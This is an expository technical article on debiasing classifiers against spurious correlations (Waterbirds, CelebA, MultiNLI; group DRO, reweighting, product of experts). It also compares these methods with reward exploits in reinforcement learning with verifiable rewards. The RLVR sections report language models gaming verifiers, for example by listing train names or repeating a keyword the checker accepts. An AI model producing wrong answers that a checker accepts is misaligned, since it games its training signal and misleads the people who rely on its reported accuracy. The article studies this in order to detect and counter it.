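# Debiasing methods for spurious correlations and their use against reward exploits in reinforcement learning

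## Shortcuts in classifiers and exploits of verifiers

Debiasing methods aim to keep a machine-learning model from relying on spurious correlations by changing how it is trained. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can recognise many cows by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on such a link. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on new data from the same source as the training set but not on data from elsewhere. In one of its examples, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal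 token on the scan, and could make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Researchers developed most debiasing methods on classifiers, models that assign each input one of a few labels. Classifiers can rely on spurious correlations, and language models trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker show a similar fault when they learn to give wrong answers that the checker accepts. Whether the debiasing methods also work on these language models depends on how similar the two faults are.

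### How a classifier learns a shortcut

The ordinary way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has equal weight, so a rule that is right on 95% of the data already greatly lowers the average loss.

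In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied spurious correlations with Waterbirds, an image dataset they built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest, so the background is the spurious feature. A *group* is one combination of label and spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups.

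The same work defined groups for two existing datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Its spurious feature is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the hypothesis. All three datasets are still used as benchmarks, for example in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). The training counts below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

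| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 |
| | landbird | water | 184 |
| | waterbird | land | 56 |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | woman | 71,629 |
| | not blond | man | 66,874 |
| | blond | woman | 22,880 |
| | blond | man | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 |
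| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 |

A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. The other 240, which show landbirds over water or waterbirds on land, are *bias-conflicting examples*, meaning that their labels are correct but the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

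When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. Researchers usually judge debiasing methods by this second figure, the *worst-group accuracy*. The average hides the problem because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose little more than a point of average accuracy. The average and worst-group accuracies were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. On the training data, even the worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9%, so the networks had fitted the rare groups, apparently by something close to memorising them, without learning a rule that held for new examples.

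A classifier that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ERM network on Waterbirds-style data and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they tested the same network on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. On the original images, the background had outweighed the bird features.

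The three datasets differ in how well the spurious feature predicts the label. On Waterbirds, the background alone is nearly enough to determine the label. On CelebA, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so gender can shift a model's prediction but doesn't determine the label. In MultiNLI, 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of pairs contain one.

Negation is also just one of several giveaways in such data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced them to the habits of crowd workers, who received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she was *not* taking money for them, and a neutral sentence by adding that she sold them to provide for her family. A known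 shortcut that enters a dataset this way is called an *artifact*.

To measure the effect of the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypothesis alone. Without the premise it could not do inference, but it still labeled 67% of an older dataset, SNLI, and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with 34 to 35% for always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) explains that such scores are worrying because inference should depend on both sentences. A classifier restricted to the shortcut in this way is called a *bias-only model*. Early bias-only models counted words and word pairs, while *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a pretrained language model, ELECTRA.

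A bias-only model exposes the artifact and also identifies the bias-conflicting examples, without anyone having to mark negation words. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI this way with a hypothesis-only classifier. The strongest full model they tested scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the bias-conflicting examples, which it got wrong.

### How a policy learns an exploit

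In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the language model being trained, called the *policy*, receives a prompt and samples several responses, called *rollouts*. A *verifier* accepts or rejects each rollout, for example by comparing its final answer with an answer key or by running its code against tests. Accepted rollouts earn a reward of 1 and rejected rollouts earn 0, and the training update makes accepted rollouts more probable. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute the method's appeal to a reward that needs few resources and no human annotation, and that seemed hard to game.

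Verifiers do make mistakes. A *false negative* is the rejection of a correct response, as when a checker compares strings and "0.5" does not match "1/2". A *false positive* is the acceptance of a wrong one. How often these errors happen matters less than whether the policy can learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without flips. They also cite a test by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". True accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. A policy can learn to repeat a keyword, but random flips give it no pattern to exploit. Tolerance of random errors varies between models, and one collapsed at 30% flips.

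An *exploit* is a way of producing wrong responses that the verifier accepts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports one that nobody had planted. In its puzzles, a model is given descriptions of some trains, told which of them go east, and asked for the rule behind it, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The verifier accepted these lists because it tested only whether the answer reproduced the given labels. Helff and colleagues detected the exploit by renaming the trains without changing their properties, since only a real rule still reproduces the labels after the renaming.

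They then trained two copies of one base model, changing only the verifier. With the label-checking verifier, a gap opened partway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned under the renaming test, and the gap kept widening. With the renaming test as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This experiment is better evidence about cause than their survey of released models, in which only those trained with RLVR used the exploit, because released models also differ in many other ways. Both the experiment and the survey used only one family of puzzles.

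Exploits also differ in how widely they work. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, define the *universality* of a wrong response as m/N, where N is the number of prompts and m is the number on which the verifier accepts that response. Their definition covers one fixed string, but the measure also applies to a recipe whose output changes with the prompt. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so its universality is 1. One wrong entry in an answer key yields an exploit for a single prompt, with universality 1/N. A mathematics checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, so the universality of that exploit falls in between. Exploits of language models used as verifiers tend to have high universality, since some of these models approve a response consisting only of a colon.

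**The advantage.** A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "group" in its name is the set of rollouts for one prompt and has nothing to do with groups in a dataset. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A positive advantage raises the probability of a rollout, and a negative one lowers it. If the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If one accepted rollout is correct and the other uses an exploit, both get +1.73. If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

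As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages on prompts where nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts succeed. If the verifier accepts one rollout in eight, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. An exploit that appears once, on a prompt too hard for the policy to solve without exploiting the verifier, is therefore reinforced especially strongly.

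**The KL-regularized optimum.** Many training runs also hold the policy π near a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They do so by subtracting a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a given prompt x, setting the derivative for each response y to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, makes r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) the same constant for every response. Solving for π gives

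π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. Suppose a reference policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time, an exploit 2% and rejected answers 88%, and β is 0.2. The factor is about 148, and at the optimum the correct answer has a probability of 79%, the exploit 16% and rejected answers 5%. The exploit is now eight times as common, but it still makes up one in six accepted responses. Li and colleagues therefore describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter, which changes how often the policy gives accepted responses but not the mix of those responses. Actual training takes gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty, so it can shift the mix in either direction, depending partly on universality.

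### Where the likeness ends

In both settings, training tends to settle on the easiest rule that satisfies the training signal. Geirhos and colleagues counted reward hacking among shortcuts, with the example of an algorithm that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Which rule is easiest depends on the learner. In their toy task of telling stars from moons, a fully connected network learned where in the picture each shape tended to appear, which the design of a convolutional network would have prevented. For a policy, it also depends on how often the policy already produces the exploit, since only responses that it samples can earn a reward. The difficulty of solving the task honestly matters too. Across the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 40 of the listed answers came from the ten easier levels of puzzle and 458 from the ten harder ones.

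Classifier shortcuts and verifier exploits differ mainly in the training signal. A dataset's labels are mostly right, including where the shortcut fails. For example, the 56 waterbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", apart from some labelling errors that LaBonte and colleagues mention. Gururangan and colleagues make the same point about language data, where artifacts do not make any single example incorrect but the sample is skewed. The data therefore already contains a few examples that contradict the shortcut, and a method can work by giving them more weight.

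A verifier's reward is wrong exactly where the exploit works. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, note that expected reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts, not on how many of the accepted responses are correct. They also prove that, for a fixed verifier without false negatives, the whole record of a training run is statistically the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Giving more weight to the prompts where an exploit succeeds would only teach the exploit faster. Outside information is needed, for example from an *audit*, which checks whether a response is truly correct without using the verifier.

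The strength of this contrast depends on how universal the exploit is. If the verifier accepts an exploit on some prompts and rejects it on others, the rejecting prompts act roughly like bias-conflicting examples, because the reward there is correct and counts against the exploit. A universal exploit has no such prompts. The closest equivalent in a dataset is a perfect correlation between the spurious feature and the label. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%.

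### What one knows about the shortcut

The choice of method depends on what is known about the shortcut. If every training example has a group label, as when the background of each Waterbirds image is recorded, training can directly target the group with the highest loss. If the groups are unlabeled but the artifact is known, as is often the case, a bias-only model can identify the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. If neither is known, the method has to infer them. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, such methods typically train two networks and use the first to find the hard minority examples for the second.

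Exploits can be classified in much the same way, by how much the engineer knows about them. An engineer may have marked the prompts on which the verifier can be fooled, may know the exploit but not where it occurs, or may only suspect an exploit because the reward is rising. With classifiers, knowing nothing about the groups is less common than it seems. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that even the methods for unknown groups tune their settings on a validation set with plenty of minority examples. For a policy, the counterpart of that validation set would be a collection of audited responses.

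## When the groups are labelled: group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a classifier to lower the loss of the group on which it does worst. It needs a group label for every training example, but the finished model classifies new examples without one. If group g has n_g training examples, the objective is

θ_DRO = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

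When the 56 images of waterbirds on land have the highest average loss of the four groups, they alone determine the group DRO objective, even though they barely affect the average loss that ERM minimizes.

*Distributionally robust optimization* trains a model for the worst of a set of possible test distributions. A very broad set, such as every distribution close to the training data, can include implausible cases and make the model too pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues restricted the set to mixtures of the labelled groups, in any proportions. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective reduces to the maximum loss over groups.

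### How the algorithm shifts its weights

An earlier algorithm for this objective picked out the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it could be unstable. Their own algorithm gives every group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and shifts them gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw a training example (x, y) from it.
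2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

In practice each step uses a batch of examples, so several weights can change at once. Suppose there are two groups, each with a weight of 0.5, and every batch contains both. Their losses are 0.1 and 1.5, and η_q is 0.1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.01) = 0.505 and the second 0.5 × exp(0.15) = 0.581. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.465 and 0.535. If the losses stayed the same for twenty steps, the second group's weight would reach 0.94.

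Only the difference between the two losses affects the weights. The difference is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, so the ratio of the weights changes by a factor of exp(0.1 × 1.4) at each step. In real training, the extra weight should bring the harder group's loss down, so the difference shrinks and the weights change more slowly. They stop changing when the losses are equal.

The adjustment adds less than 5% to the running time. For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence for networks comes from experiments.

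An engineer could also choose the weights once and keep them fixed. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues show that some fixed set of weights leads to the same model as group DRO. They also construct a non-convex example with two data points, where group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0. On real data, sampling all groups equally often came within six percentage points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

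### Why a network must not fit all its training data

Group DRO can do little to improve a network that already fits every training example. Losses cannot be negative, so if the average loss is close to zero, the loss in each group must be small too. With an average of 0.0001 on Waterbirds, the loss on waterbirds on land can be at most about 0.0086, even if those 56 images account for all of the loss. The maximum over groups is then also close to zero, and the gradients are tiny. The network may still misclassify new waterbirds on land, but the training loss barely reflects this.

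Large networks reach this state under ordinary settings. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues used two kinds of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its data. An *L2 penalty* adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. *Early stopping* ends training before the network has memorized the rare examples. They trained the image networks for one pass through the data, instead of the 300 passes used in ordinary runs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. They trained BERT, the language model they used for MultiNLI, for three passes instead of 20.

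These are the test accuracies, in percent, from their 2019 experiments:

| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| | strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| | early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
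| | strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| | early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| | early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO matched ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA and beat it by less than a point on MultiNLI. With early stopping, it beat ERM by 63 points on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Stronger L2 penalties on MultiNLI gave results similar to or worse than those without a penalty.

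Regularization alone made ERM much worse on the rare groups of both image datasets. A strong L2 penalty keeps the network from fitting all the training data, and ERM then fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. On Waterbirds, ERM with this penalty classified only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* images correctly, while group DRO with the same penalty classified 97.5% correctly. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

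The Waterbirds result with standard settings fits this argument less well. Group DRO gained 17 points there, although both networks had fitted all their training data. When the loss vanishes, the objective barely distinguishes between networks that fit everything. Two training procedures may still arrive at different networks, and group DRO had weighted the groups differently during training.

### Small groups

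Even a regularized network overfits small groups. In the Waterbirds run with the strong L2 penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Training loss therefore predicts test loss less reliably for a small group than for a large one. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data.

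On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and only 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training still prioritizes the small group when the two measured losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4 the correction was too strong, and the model did worse on the large groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. After a wider search over settings, the highest worst-group accuracies for group DRO were 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

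Such searches proved important. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that group DRO failed altogether on CelebA with an L2 penalty of 1.0, the value that had worked on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy on validation images became unstable after about 100 passes through the training data, while its training accuracy stayed near 100%. They got steadier results by applying group DRO only to the network's last layer, which has too few parameters to memorize much.

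Choosing the settings also requires validation data with enough examples from the rare groups. The Waterbirds validation set has them because its makers split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested that harder case. Eight of their nine datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. Each minority group had two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Group DRO raised the mean of the four group accuracies on all nine datasets, but its effect on the worst group varied widely. On one set of tissue images, where the shortcut was the colour cast of a hospital's equipment,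 worst-group accuracy rose from 42.1% to 75.6%. On a version of the blond-hair task it rose from 38.2% to 39.4%, and on a smile-detection task with a watermark as the shortcut it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

Delzer and Bender give two reasons for the modest gains. They applied group DRO to networks already trained with ERM, so the loss was often close to zero from the start, and eight images may be too few to represent a group. Their experiment does not show how much each reason contributed, and group DRO might have done better if used to train the networks from scratch. A method that generates new minority images did best on six of the nine datasets, but it used a second network, trained on balanced data, to label those images.

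Group DRO has performed well when the groups are larger. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) compared ten methods, including ERM, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, which was 0.2 and 1.7 points below the best method on each dataset.

Jo and colleagues were mainly concerned with changes *within* a rare group. When they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 59.8%. The group labels were correct, but the training examples did not represent the people in the test. Their version of group DRO reached 72.1%. Before each update, it moves the network's internal representation of an example a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. The distance is at most ε/√n_g, where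 n_g is the size of the group, so examples from smaller groups can move further.

Jo and colleagues also looked at labelling errors in Waterbirds, where three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". With the labels corrected, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Group DRO gives a group more weight when its loss is high, whether the cause is a shortcut or wrong labels, so it relies on the labels in the hard groups being mostly right.

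### The cost of group labels

A training set with group labels takes more work to build than an ordinary one because someone must record the spurious feature as well as the class. Methods that train without group labels still use some to choose among models, as in the comparisons in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

The labels do not have to describe the spurious feature exactly. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% for ERM.

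Automatic labelling is less dependable. Delzer and Bender used a tool called SpRAy, which maps the image regions behind each prediction and clusters similar maps. Even with much tuning and sorting by hand, it produced accurate labels only when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. For gender it produced no usable labels. On the smile-detection task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the true ones. The worse labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement, which Delzer and Bender attribute to a tiny validation set that made the choice of model unreliable.

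### When only some examples have group labels

Group DRO needs fewer labelled examples if a network predicts the remaining group labels. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to predict group labels, then ran group DRO with the predictions. With 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 per group for validation, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, close to the 90.9% that group DRO reached with every label. The gap was wider on CelebA, at 83.8% against 89.3%. The group predictor also received the class label, so for an image labelled as a waterbird it only had to recognise the background. Without the class label, the final model's worst-group accuracy often fell by ten points or more.

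Prediction errors are a particular danger for rare groups. If the predictor mistook the background of 7% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, 74 of them would join the waterbirds on land and outnumber the 56 that belong there. Sohoni and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this. Apart from constants and logarithms, the worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most

r/q + 1/√(qn)

where r is the predictor's error rate, q is the rarest group's share of the data and n is the number of training examples. On Waterbirds, r was about 0.085 for the group that the predictor handled worst, and q is 0.012, so the first term is about 7. A bound that loose guarantees very little.

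The results were much better than the bound because the errors did fairly little harm. In the example above, real waterbirds on land would still make up about 40% of their predicted group, compared with 5% of all waterbirds, so extra weight on that group mostly discourages the shortcut. Sohoni and colleagues checked this by flipping true group labels at random, at the same rates as the predictor's errors. In most settings, group DRO did about as well with the flipped labels as with the predicted ones.

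However, the work is greater than the number of labels suggests. Someone going through the waterbird images in random order will look at about 625 to find 32 on land. On CelebA, finding 32 men takes about 560 photographs of blond people.

Labelling a random sample avoids the search but may include very few of the rare examples. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) had group labels for about 10% of Waterbirds, including five waterbirds on land. Group DRO trained on only the labelled images classified 44% of that minority group correctly, compared with 60% for ERM trained on the whole dataset.

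Lokhande and colleagues chose not to predict the missing labels because a group may be a person's race or sex, which that person may have wanted to keep private. Their method considers every assignment of the unlabelled examples that roughly matches the known group proportions, and trains on the one with the highest loss. In effect, it places high-loss examples in small groups that already have a large weight. If the proportions are accurate, this loss is very likely at least as high as the true group DRO loss, so reducing it also reduces an upper bound on the true loss. This caution reduced accuracy. The method reached 65% on the Waterbirds minority group and 49% on CelebA's, while group DRO with all the labels reached 83% and 80%.

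## When the artifact is known: bias-only models, reweighting and product of experts

If the artifact is known, a bias-only model can replace group labels. The probability it gives to the correct label shows how well the shortcut works on each example. Training can then focus on the examples where the shortcut fails.

### Building a bias-only model

The simplest way to build a bias-only model is to hide part of the input, as in the hypothesis-only classifiers. For FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia evidence, the model receives only the claim.

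Other shortcuts involve the whole input. Classifiers trained on MultiNLI tend to predict "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) modeled this shortcut with a small linear classifier whose only inputs were measurements of the overlap between the two sentences, such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise.

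A bias-only model should capture as little as possible of the real task. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) tried one that used the words of both sentences but not their order. It reached 81.2% accuracy on SNLI, partly because words carry real evidence about meaning. Using it to debias ESIM, an older network, lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI test data from 88.0% to 62.3%, while using a hypothesis-only model lowered it only to 86.3%.

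Data written by language models has artifacts too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone correctly labeled 72% of SNLI and 88% of a similar test set written by GPT-4.

### Weighting each example

Let b be the class probabilities from the bias-only model, p those from the main model, and y the correct class. *Reweighting* multiplies the ordinary loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct class:

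loss = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y

An example that the shortcut solves with 90% confidence keeps a tenth of its weight. *Debiased focal loss*, which Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) proposed in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, adds an exponent:

loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y

Setting γ = 0 gives ERM, and γ = 1 gives reweighting. Larger values further reduce the weight of examples that can be solved with the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default.

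Deleting the examples that the bias-only model gets right is a cruder option. Gururangan and colleagues warned that this can create a new artifact. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word remains only in entailment and neutral examples and becomes a clue for those labels. When He and colleagues tried deletion on MultiNLI with a classifier built on word overlap and negation, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 51.7%.

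### Product of experts

*Product of experts* keeps every example at full weight but trains the two models as a team. It multiplies their probabilities class by class and rescales the result to sum to one:

q = softmax(log p + log b), or q_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j

The loss is −log q_y, and it updates only the main model's parameters. At test time, the bias-only model is discarded and predictions come from p alone. The three groups named above each proposed this form of debiasing in 2019, building on a way of combining models that Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002. Reward models and reinforcement learning policies can also be trained with a removable part that captures the shortcut.

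Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Suppose that, given the label, the biased features are independent of the rest of the input. Then

P(y | input) ∝ P(y | rest) · P(y | biased features) / P(y)

The combined model learns to match the left-hand side. The bias-only model supplies the second factor on the right, so the main model learns to supply the first. The last factor, P(y), has no effect when all classes are equally common.

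**The gradient.** The main model computes a score z_k, called a *logit*, for each class, and p = softmax(z). Since log p_k and z_k differ by the same constant for every class, q = softmax(z + log b). The derivative of the loss is therefore

∂loss/∂z_k = q_k − 1 if k is the correct class, and q_k otherwise

ERM has the same derivative with p in place of q. On the correct logit, the gradient has size 1 − p_y under ERM and 1 − q_y under product of experts. If the shortcut solves an example, b_y is close to 1. Unless the main model strongly favours another class, q_y is then also close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. If the bias-only model gives every class the same probability, q equals p and training proceeds as under ERM.

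Take three classes, an untrained main model with p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a bias-only model with b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The product q then equals b. These are the sizes of the gradient on the correct logit:

| Method | First class is correct | Second class is correct |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reweighting | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 |

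All three debiasing methods shrink the example's gradient to almost zero when the shortcut is right. When the shortcut is wrong, reweighting makes the gradient slightly smaller than under ERM, while product of experts makes it almost 50% larger.

The methods also differ in their average effect on the model. Suppose the bias-only model is well calibrated, so that for inputs like this one, the first class is correct 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Under product of experts, the first logit gets an upward push of 0.10 on 90% of these inputs and a downward push of 0.90 on the other 10%. These pushes cancel on average, so the untrained model learns nothing from the shortcut.

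Reweighting reduces the first class's share of the total weight from 90% to 49%. A balanced share would be one third, so the shortcut remains somewhat useful. With γ = 2, the share drops to 9%, and the shortcut becomes evidence against the first class.

The gap between reweighting and product of experts is larger when the shortcut only rules out a class. Clark and colleagues added a code to each MultiNLI hypothesis that named the correct label only 3% of the time. The bias-only model could eliminate one class but had to split its probability between the other two, so reweighting gave nearly every example a weight of about one half. On test data with random codes, ERM reached 68.1% accuracy, reweighting 70.4% and product of experts 77.3%. A model trained with random codes reached 78.9%.

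No method of this kind works if the shortcut solves every training example. He et al. added a label name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis and varied how often it was the correct label. When the name was correct in 90% of training examples and random in the rest, ERM lost about 20 points on test data where the name was always random. Product of experts with a hypothesis-only model lost at most about 5. When the name was always correct in training, product of experts had a gradient of zero on every example, and all the models could only guess. They conclude that such a case requires new or altered data.

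### Learning when to trust the bias-only model

Product of experts can go wrong if the main model can detect when the bias-only model is unreliable. In another test by Clark and colleagues, a code at the start of the hypothesis usually matched the label in one group of examples, which made up 80% of the data, and was random in the rest. A marker at the end showed which group an example belonged to, but the bias-only model received only the code. On examples with a random code, the main model learned to offset the bias-only model's misleading prediction. When used alone, it gave the class indicated by the code a probability of 22.5%, instead of the 33% an unbiased model would have given.

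Their *learned-mixin* method lets the main model control how much the bias-only model counts:

q = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

Here g(x) is a non-negative number that the method computes from the main model's last hidden layer. It was close to 0 on the examples with random codes and about 1.9 on the others. The method's accuracy on test data with random codes was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts and 63.2% for ERM.

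g(x) can shrink towards zero everywhere, which turns the method back into ERM. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with distracting sentences, where g averaged 0.13 and the F1 score was 42.3, about the same as ERM's 42.5. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps g large by making the bias-only part confident. The F1 score rose to 51.8, but on ordinary questions it was 75.9, below ERM's 80.6.

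They chose the strength of this penalty on the test sets because they had no other data with a similar shift. The best values ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments, so an engineer without such data would have little basis for choosing one. The method does not always need the penalty. On a visual question-answering dataset whose typical answers change between training and test, learned-mixin scored 48.7% without it and 52.1% with it, compared with 39.2% for ERM and 39.9% for product of experts.

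### Results on language inference and fact verification

Researchers usually test these methods on three test sets. HANS contains premise-hypothesis pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and half of the pairs are not entailments. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The *hard* subset of MultiNLI contains the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. FEVER-Symmetric pairs each claim with evidence for different labels, so the claim alone doesn't help predict the label.

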